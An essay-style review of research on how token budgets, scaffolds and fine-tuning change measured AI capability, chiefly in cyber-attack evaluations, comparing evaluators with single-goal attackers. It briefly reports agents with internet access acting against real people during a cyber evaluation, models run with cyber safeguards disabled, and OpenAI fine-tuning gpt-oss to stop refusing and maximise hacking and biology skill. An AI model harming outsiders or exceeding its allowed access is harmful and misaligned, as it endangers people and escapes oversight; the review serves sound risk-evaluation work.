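AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes serial from parallel use of compute. In serial use, all the tokens go into one long attempt, where the model can explore, notice its mistakes and fix them. In parallel use, the tester divides the tokens among several shorter attempts that each start afresh, in the hope that one succeeds. A long attempt eventually exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once, so AISI has the model summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary.

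Whether it is better to spend a token budget on one long attempt or several short ones depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one attempt that used the whole budget with ten that each used a tenth of it. The ten counted as a success if any of them worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the success rate was 42 percent with one long attempt and 61 percent with ten short ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software-engineering problems, the rate rose only from 67 to 70 percent, and the short attempts did not overtake the long one until the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens. An attempt at a programming problem apparently needs many tokens before it makes progress.

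A cap on tokens affects long tasks most. For each of 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI took the successful run by any model that used the fewest tokens. The number of tokens rose roughly as the time a skilled person would need, raised to the power 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. An hour-long task typically needed millions. With a cap of 2.5 million, a model gets a full attempt at a ten-minute task but may run out of tokens early in an eight-hour one, however capable it is.

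### Two simulated networks

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that ends with the theft of data from a protected database. The other, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the attacker already has a way into the network, and nobody is defending it.

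The models' performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the token budget and had not levelled off at 100 million tokens, the largest budget tested. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens. If it was the model that improved by 59 percent, it averaged about 15.6 steps with 100 million, which makes b 5.8 steps. Dividing the tokens among five domains would then lower its average by about four steps.

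Better models made a larger difference than bigger budgets. With the same 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 averaged only 1.7 steps, so the average rose almost sixfold in 18 months. The best single run reached step 22, which Folkerts and colleagues equated with about 6 of the 14 hours that a human expert would need for the whole attack. AISI has since put that total at roughly 20 hours. On the industrial range, even the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

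### Tasks that models solve only late in a run

Evaluators used to have a good reason to set modest token budgets, because earlier models lost track of their work and could not recover from failures, so extra tokens mostly added cost. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, this began to change with the models of November 2025. AISI and Irregular, the company that had tested GPT-5's hacking skill, each used some of their private hacking tasks to test models released before and during that month. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, the same limit it gave GPT-5.4 Thinking.

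Models' success rates on AISI's tasks rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the token budget. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. These figures make b, the gain from each tenfold increase in budget, about 18 percentage points. An evaluator with 10 million tokens, a fifth of the larger budget, would record a success rate of 17 or 18 percent.

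AISI could not say precisely how much of the ability to use a large budget came from the model and how much from the scaffold. It also had too few runs to estimate the true success rates exactly, but it had enough to show that they rose.

The runs were cheap. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to $20 for most of the harder ones, though it approached $100 for a few.

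Irregular suggests dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If one in five $10 runs works, each success costs $50. On difficult tasks, this cost starts high because hardly any short runs succeed, and it falls as the token budget grows. It then rises again because extra tokens only prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. An attacker who is paying for results would do best to stop runs near the lowest point and start new ones, while an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can do the task at all has reason to let runs continue past that point.

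### Gains on other kinds of task

McFadyen and colleagues extended this work to software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. All the models used the same simple scaffold. Each model had ten attempts per task, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without.

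The table shows the average gain from raising each benchmark's usual budget to a larger one. Its last two columns apply the logarithmic model to those averages.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase, b | Loss from a five-way split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | 8.2 |
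| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose by only 1.3 points because the larger budget was not much larger than the usual one. Per tenfold increase in tokens, models were still gaining almost as much there as on FrontierMath. These rates are rough, because gains varied widely between models and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The rate can also change as the budget grows. AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent, so SWE-Bench Pro's low rate applies only near the top of the budget range.

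HealthBench is the clearest exception. It contains medical conversations that an automated grader scores against criteria written by doctors. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, although the researchers let the models use more than 600 times as many. The models had no tools and could not test whether their advice was right. McFadyen and colleagues caution that the plateau might reflect missing knowledge, an unsuitable scaffold or a limit of the grader.

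Letting models answer repeatedly raised the share of good answers on HealthBench by 14 percentage points when the researchers counted each model's best answer. But models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and a user without the doctors' criteria would not know which to keep.

Feedback also made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where answering repeatedly raised the model's score by 25 points when it learned whether each answer was right and by 9 points when it did not. AISI therefore expects extra computing to help most in coding, hacking and mathematics, where a model can check its own work. This makes the slopes for hacking a poor guide to how much extra computing would help in biology.

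*Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also reports little benefit from either longer or repeated attempts for agents with tools. It tested ten general-purpose agents, which had to choose their tools from a large and varied collection.

AISI has not yet found a token budget at which gains on hacking tasks stop. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier AISI results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. This is a problem for evaluators who report the score at which a model levels off because, as METR (2026) points out, no such score exists if the model keeps improving. METR describes the alternative of choosing a target score and reporting the least spending that reaches it. This may be the more useful figure for assessing misuse, since it can be compared directly with an attacker's budget.

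### A twentyfold budget and a sevenfold time horizon

AISI also reports its results as a time horizon, but uses an 80 percent success rate instead of METR's 50 percent. According to AISI, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened this horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the strongest models in its study.

A budget 20 times as large thus gave a horizon seven times as long. If the horizon grows as a power of the budget, the exponent is

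log(7) / log(20) ≈ 0.65.

An evaluator who divided the tokens equally among five domains would have a fifth as many for hacking. The horizon would then shrink by a factor of 5^0.65, or about 2.8, from 14 hours to about 5. This estimate comes from two points and assumes that the exponent is the same at every budget between them.

As a partial check, one other model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours over the same range of budgets, which gives an exponent of 0.60 and a factor of 2.6. The agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates are not independent because they rely on the same set of tasks.

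A factor of 2.8 is substantial compared with the pace of progress. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models, measured with 2.5 million tokens, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, horizons take about seven months to grow 2.8-fold, so an evaluator with a fifth of the tokens would in effect be that far behind one with the full budget. The lag would be shorter if progress has sped up since, as AISI's later results suggest.

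The 14-hour figure is uncertain. The longest task in the suite used in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* takes 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon would lie beyond every task. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI had timed few human experts on those. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens, so an evaluator using these tasks could cut its budget from 12.5 million to 2.5 million tokens without seeing a lower success rate. The same cut might lower the success rate substantially on harder tasks.

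Factors other than tokens also limit the horizon. If tokens were the only limit, and if token needs grow no faster than human working time, a twentyfold budget should have lengthened the horizon at least twentyfold. It grew sevenfold, so models presumably fail many of the longer tasks for other reasons, such as a mistake they never notice, and a larger budget will not fix all of those.

### What evaluators have to divide

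The calculation assumes that an evaluator with five domains has a fifth of the tokens for each attempt, which is unlikely at these prices. Running each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks five times, at $10 a run, would cost $3,550. Similar programmes for all five domains would cost less than $18,000 in total, which is small compared with the salaries of the people running them.

An evaluator may have other reasons for a low cap. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. An attacker has no use for comparable scores. The cap understates what the best models can do, as AISI acknowledges, so a developer could mistake a figure meant to track progress for an estimate of what a model can achieve, especially if the published result omits the token budget. McFadyen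 and colleagues found that 42 of 61 sources reporting benchmark scores gave no token limit.

The number of runs is a bigger burden on evaluators than the price of each run. AISI says testing is expensive because a reliable estimate requires many tasks and repeats. Running each of the 71 tasks five times costs $3,550. An attacker could spend the same amount on 355 attempts at a single task. The attacker has this advantage because they have only one goal, and they have it even when the evaluator tests only for hacking.

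Cost will matter more as tasks get longer. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. At $60 for 50 million tokens, the upper end of AISI's costs, a billion tokens would cost $1,200, and running 100 such tasks five times each would cost $600,000. At that price, an evaluator might well cut the token budget or the number of repeats, while an attacker could still afford several $1,200 attempts at one target.

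Staff time is already scarce. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Twelve runs of that length would take almost eight days one after another, but AISI tested the model in four days, so it must have run several at once.

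Evaluators also have to protect other people from their tests. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests while several of its teams tightened internet access and added live monitoring. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work. A criminal would not have paused or reassigned staff to make these changes.

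A larger token budget also gives a single-goal attacker little advantage over other users. Folkerts and colleagues note that the gains on their ranges required no particular technical skill from the operator. Someone pursuing five goals could raise the limit for each one for a few dollars more per attempt. If a test with a low cap misses a capability, that is mostly because of the budget the evaluator chose, and the evaluator could fix this by raising the cap without changing how many domains they cover.

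### Newer models and harder ranges

Larger budgets matter more for newer models. For models released in the year before its study, AISI found that horizons grew about 60 percent faster when it estimated them at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps the lower cap will therefore underestimate both the newest models and how fast they are improving. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, while their token use fell less regularly.

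*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. MIRI also estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute when it runs to match the larger model. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore make up some of the difference by running it with more compute, though perhaps not on the hardest tasks.

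AISI's July 2026 tests of models with downloadable weights show where this can fail. AISI gave each model ten runs at The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens. It reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the range. AISI had not tuned its set-up for the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

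A model can also improve between tests while keeping the same name. AISI tested an early checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but did not solve Cooling Tower, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, chance could easily explain the difference on The Last Ones. The first solutions of Cooling Tower are stronger evidence that the model had improved. A larger token budget for the early checkpoint might not have revealed what the later one could do.

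By December AISI needed a harder test, so it used Zero Energy, a cyber range with stronger security than the earlier ones and no deliberately planted weak route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra's cost about 60 percent less.

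According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a configuration error made the test easier than AISI had intended by giving the models too much access to internal systems at the start. The network also had automated defences but no security team watching it. In a separate outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular used different targets, so the two results are compatible.

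Thesis9 quotes AISI as calling the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". This applies to the failures too, since AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

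## Experiments that tried to improve general-purpose agents

Raising a token limit takes no skill and often costs only a few dollars, but improving a scaffold or fine-tuning a model takes staff time, which evaluators must divide among risk domains. If that work raises scores a lot, an attacker who puts all their time into one task has a real advantage. Researchers have tested such improvements mostly on software, research and question-answering tasks, and the gains they report range from nothing measurable to about 36 percentage points.

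### Gains measured in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques for improving a model after its main training, such as giving it tools, prompting it to reason step by step, or having it write many answers and choosing one. Other researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, so Davidson and colleagues converted the results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with a technique, and a model without the technique would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

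Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, under the same title, gives a typical gain of 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. In one example, a small model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and a fine-tuned copy of it picked the best. Together they outperformed a model that had taken 26 times as much compute to train. Fine-tuning the copy took about 0.05 percent of the small model's training compute, but each answer then took roughly 200 times as much compute to produce.

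For some techniques Davidson and colleagues had to extrapolate. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, and k times the compute adds d points, then a technique that adds g points has a compute-equivalent gain of

k^(g/d).

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 and had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train. LATS, a scaffold that searches through many possible sequences of steps, scored 39 points higher than the simpler ReAct. At the same rate, that improvement is equivalent to using 10^(39/15), or about 400, times as much training compute. Davidson and colleagues called this estimate very uncertain. It would have been about 90 if GPT-4 had led by 20 points.

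Many techniques help with only one kind of task, so a gain of 20 on one benchmark does not make a model as useful as 20 times the training compute would. This matters less to a single-goal attacker, who has only one kind of task.

The measure works badly for agents. A model without a scaffold cannot run commands however much it is trained, so there may be no C′ to calculate. Davidson and colleagues also relied on results from papers whose authors may have chosen benchmarks that favoured their own techniques, and suspected that combining techniques brings diminishing returns. Step-by-step reasoning and tools are now standard in commercial agents, so an attacker who added them to a current model would probably gain much less than the 2023 figures.

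### METR's attempt to improve GPT-4

In March 2024 METR reported an experiment that separated a developer's improvements from those an outsider could add. The 195 tasks included repairing faulty servers, copying a simple web game and answering difficult science questions. METR first ran three versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold: the model before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, the first released version and the June 2023 update. It then kept the June version and improved the scaffold in three stages. In the last stage, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

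The untrained version solved 5 percent of the tasks and the June version 30 percent. METR compared this gain to the one from moving its best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work on the scaffold then raised the success rate from 30 to 38 percent, but this increase was not statistically significant. Both figures have a margin of error of 6 points. If the errors were independent, the margin on the difference would be about 8.5 points, so the true gain could have been zero or as much as 16 points.

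Anyone who uses the released model benefits from OpenAI's training, so only the 8 points are an advantage an attacker might have over an evaluator. The 8 points also limit how much splitting effort could have mattered here. If skipping all of METR's scaffold work would have lowered the score by 8 points, doing a fifth of it should have lowered the score by no more than that.

METR gave several reasons why the gain might be larger on dangerous tasks. OpenAI had presumably already trained GPT-4 on ordinary tasks like those in the test, so less obvious tasks might leave more room for easy improvements. Only two of the 195 tasks involved hacking, and they carried 2 percent of the weight in the total score, while question answering and reasoning carried about 61 percent. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, which offered limited methods. METR also did not try some obvious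 techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations, and expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

Other choices may have exaggerated the gains. METR picked tasks that it expected to be neither trivial nor impossible for these agents, which tends to magnify differences between them. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the untrained version, so that version's 5 percent score was probably too low.

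Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. METR concluded that a tester can easily lower a score by accident. Its work on o1-preview later that year showed that a scaffold can suit one model and not another.

### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

Companies have since put far more work into scaffolds for their own coding agents than METR put into its scaffolds. In February 2026 METR tested whether this mattered by comparing Anthropic's Claude Code with a simple ReAct scaffold, both running Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe, both running GPT-5. Triframe, which METR first built for o1-preview, has the model propose several actions at each step, rate them and carry out the best.

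METR used a bootstrap to judge whether the differences in time horizon could be due to chance. This method repeatedly draws random samples from the original results, with some results appearing several times and others not at all, and recalculates both horizons for each sample. Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7 percent of samples, which is close to an even split between the two scaffolds. Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5 percent. This is some evidence that Triframe is better, but by the usual standard METR could call Codex worse only if it had the longer horizon in fewer than 2.5 percent of samples.

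These percentages are not success rates, and they do not measure the size of a difference. A figure near 50 percent does not prove that two scaffolds are equally good, because it can also result from testing on too few tasks to detect a real difference.

METR checked other explanations too. It raised Claude Code's limit from 8 million tokens to 32 million in case the agent had needed more, but the time horizon barely changed. It also read the records of tasks on which the commercial products had done much worse and corrected some scoring errors. Some of the remaining failures came from habits suited to working with a person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user to reply, and Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the end even after finding that the solution was poor.

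The result is reassuring for an evaluator who uses a competent general scaffold, at least on tasks like METR's. It does not show how much a scaffold built for one harmful task would improve performance, because Claude Code and Codex are also general products.

### Coding agents compared with repeated runs

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, or at most four tasks. We can't draw conclusions about hacking from the six security tasks, where, with both models combined, one scaffold succeeded once in 12 attempts and the other two succeeded twice each.

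The scaffolds differed much more in token use. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, with a similar success rate. The difference in price was probably smaller, since OpenCode's total includes repeated text that developers usually bill at a discount. Even so, an attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with the cheaper scaffold.

Vats and Golev ran each combination only once, so some of the 8 points may be due to chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, checked for chance variation by rerunning the same agent with nothing changed. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13 percent of the tasks, the same share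 as repeating a run. Switching models changed the outcome of 26 percent.

They also ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks, which allowed more precise comparisons. Eight of the 12 comparisons between two scaffolds with the same model ruled out a difference of more than 5 points.

Liu and Han did find some larger differences. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with one of the Qwen models. The main reason seems to be that OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. But with a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. An evaluator therefore cannot pick one scaffold in advance and expect it to be the best for every model.

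The cut-off responses are an ordinary fault that someone could find by reading the logs, like the missing instruction in Google's work on CyberSecEval 2. Liu and Han cite a more extreme case, in which a scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one. Faults like these can create a much larger gap between an evaluator's results and an attacker's than the choice between two working scaffolds does. Evaluators who cover many domains have less time to look for these faults, but running a second scaffold would expose some of them with little extra work.

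*ReCreate* (2026) presents an older result that seems to favour trying many scaffolds. With GPT-4o on 300 software problems, the best of five scaffolds solved 147, while the five solved 184 between them. *ReCreate* attributes the other 37 to differences between the scaffolds. But five runs of the best scaffold would probably also have solved more than 147 in total, so it is unclear how many of the 37 required a different scaffold.

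### Larger differences on the same model

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified in the team's simple scaffold, while the best public result with the same model was 62.2 percent. The team had deliberately put little work into elicitation. The best scaffolds usually gave the model more computing power and used prompts written for the benchmark, such as separate instructions for finding a bug and testing the repair. The 29-point difference therefore reflects a larger budget, work aimed at one kind of task, and a comparison of one team's first attempt with the best result from many teams.

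Pimpale and colleagues forecast that in January 2026 simple agents would score 54 percent on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents 87 percent. For Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, they forecast a much smaller difference, with 55 percent for simple agents and 66 percent for the best. They thought this was probably because far fewer people had tried to raise scores on Cybench. If so, the small difference reflects how little work people had done more than how much improvement was possible. The same problem could arise in any risk domain with few specialists.

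An even larger difference appeared with Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers at Princeton University run *CORE-Bench Hard*, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers. Their page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists a score of 42 percent for the model in CORE-Agent, their own scaffold for the benchmark. Their page for *Claude Code* lists 78 percent for the same model in Anthropic's product. The run with Claude Code cost about half as much, so a bigger budget does not explain the difference. After correcting some grading errors by hand, the researchers declared the benchmark solved.

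METR had found no advantage for Claude Code over ReAct with the same model. CORE-Agent was therefore probably limiting Opus 4.5's performance, although the tasks also differed. A general product did better here than a scaffold built for a single benchmark, so specialisation does not guarantee better elicitation. An evaluator who had used only CORE-Agent would have recorded 42 percent for Opus 4.5, the same score that the older Opus 4.1 achieved in Claude Code.

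*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared scaffolds more systematically. GAIA is a set of questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace tested five models in three scaffolds: ReAct; one with separate roles for planning, acting and rating; and one that wrote a whole plan before acting. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold. The first two columns of figures leave out runs affected by a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models, and the last column counts failed runs as wrong answers.

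| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions | Harder questions, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Anthropic's three models fit this prediction on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus 4.7 scored 84 percent with its best scaffold and 56 percent with ReAct, the largest difference in the study.

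That 28-point difference has several weaknesses as evidence about scaffolds. It falls to 14 points if the failed runs count as wrong answers. ReAct also had a web browser but lacked the search tool and text editor that the other two scaffolds had. In Starace's statistical model, those two scaffolds, which had identical tools, gave Opus almost the same advantage over ReAct, so better tools may explain much of the gain. The effect of a scaffold is clearer for Haiku on the easier questions. When Haiku had to write a whole plan first, it did clearly worse than in either of the other scaffolds, including the one with the same tools.

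Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, and a separate planning step may help a model more when it does not reason at length before acting. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 348 were missing. The study shows that the choice of set-up can still matter for strong models, but it is weaker evidence that special work on a scaffold would add 28 points to a current model used normally.

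### RAND's second attempt at the same hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to test whether AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use leading AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest series of tasks, completion rates with AI were 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants, but the estimated benefits of AI were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder series, with or without AI.

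In April 2026 RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it simple prompts with no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the earlier trial, people had worked with chatbots for up to eight hours.

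Both the models and the way of using them had changed, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The 2025 participants had to understand a chatbot's advice and act on it themselves, while Claude Code could run commands and correct its own mistakes. Refusals had also slowed people down in the first trial, where half of those with AI access had at least one request refused. To measure the effect of the better models alone, RAND would have had to give the new ones to people as chatbots or run the old ones in Claude Code.

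Some of the times and costs may also understate what an attack from scratch would require. In one case, a model built on progress that another model had already made on the same target. The challenges also had no active defenders.

Still, RAND did not need a specialist scaffold, so focusing on a single goal explains little of the improvement. An evaluator would have seen the improvement by spending $20 on a standard agent, but might have missed it by testing the new models only as chatbots.

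### Whether better models make special work unnecessary

Pimpale and colleagues expected agents with a simple scaffold to reach 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028, almost two years after the best agents. In Liu and Han's 2026 tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored roughly 92 percent across the easier and harder tasks in mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model only a command line. Pimpale and colleagues had expected that level at that point only from agents with much better elicitation. They had also warned that their forecast might be too cautious because their method did not account for models that reason at length.

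Developers may be doing more of the elicitation themselves. A commenter on the forum post *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad* argues that developers have drawn out much of what models can easily do through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. The commenter's best guess is that the gap between what models show and what they could do has stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4. Models may still underperform on messier tasks whose results are hard to check. As a rough upper limit for those tasks, the commenter suggests assuming that better elicitation could make a model perform as well as it does on the tasks developers train it for.

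This limit would be useful in biology or persuasion, but it could be far too high, because a model that programs well may lack the knowledge for a laboratory task. METR's 2024 warning still applies here, since developers have more reason to train a model to do well at programming than at harmful tasks.

High scores also leave little room for a scaffold to help. In Liu and Han's tests, Opus 5.5 solved 93 to 95 percent of the easier tasks in all three scaffolds, so even a perfect scaffold could have added only 5 to 7 points. It solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks in every run. That suggests the scaffold mattered little there too, but with so few tasks, Liu and Han would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

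Expertise and special tools also seem to help still. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. This is a correlation, and more work per instruction does not necessarily mean harder tasks. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, a specialist tool helped Claude Sonnet 5, which had come 15th of 18 models in Booz Allen's hacking test.

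On any fixed set of tasks, better models probably shrink the part of the capability gap that comes from focus. Once a standard agent can do a task, months of specialized work can only help it do the task more cheaply or reliably. But an attacker can then turn to harder tasks, where specialized work may matter again. A smaller gap does not mean less danger, because people without the skill or patience to build anything can now do what RAND's participants could not.

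All the comparisons since 2024 left the models unchanged. METR thought in 2024 that full access to a model's weights might bring substantially stronger results than OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on the records of one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, far more than models without that training. This dependence on one scaffold is a problem for a company selling a general product, but not for an attacker who needs the model to work in only one.

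## OpenAI's attempt to act as the attacker with gpt-oss

Most of the experiments so far changed the software around a model or the amount of computing it could use. An attacker who has the weights can also retrain the model for a single purpose. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff did this with gpt-oss-120b before the company published its weights in August 2025. They fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, then tested its capabilities.

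### A release that OpenAI cannot undo

Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and run it on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune the model after its release, and that the company could not then add safeguards or withdraw access. The developer of a hosted model can still do both if it learns that its tests missed a dangerous capability.

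The capability gap of an open-weight model can therefore keep growing as long as anyone keeps a copy. The developer also has no dependable safeguards to fall back on if its argument that the model lacks dangerous capabilities fails. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists 16 unsolved problems in this area and finds little research on safety tools made for open-weight models.

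Attackers also benefit from other people's work. Wallace and colleagues note that, for many open models, people have already published versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. METR (2025), which reviewed the study for OpenAI, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model extensively for its own purposes and publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that model without paying for the retraining. OpenAI told its reviewers to leave such cases out.

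### The attacker OpenAI imitated

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a large computing budget, perhaps millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it a good deal further. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (Mowshowitz, 2025) estimates that the computing for gpt-oss-120b's original training cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million. An attacker with that much money could have paid for the same computing, so they would mainly lack the data and know-how to build such a model. Wallace and colleagues do not report what their own experiments cost.

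OpenAI first made a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests. It then trained one version further for biology and another for hacking, using its best internal training methods. For comparison, it used three Chinese open-weight models, human experts in biology, and its own o3 model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High capability, which in biology means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss did worse than o3, OpenAI could argue that this version was below High too.

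### Small gains from extra biology training

OpenAI used four main biology tests. The first covers practical knowledge that laboratory workers seldom write down, and the second asks for long answers about biological threats. In the third, ProtocolQA, the model has to find errors in published laboratory protocols. The fourth, TroubleshootingBench, does the same with protocols that experts wrote for the test and that are not available online. Wallace and colleagues report these scores, in percent:

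| Model | Practical knowledge | Long answers | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, original | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Without refusals | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Without refusals, with web browser | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with extra biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3, without refusals, with web browser | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
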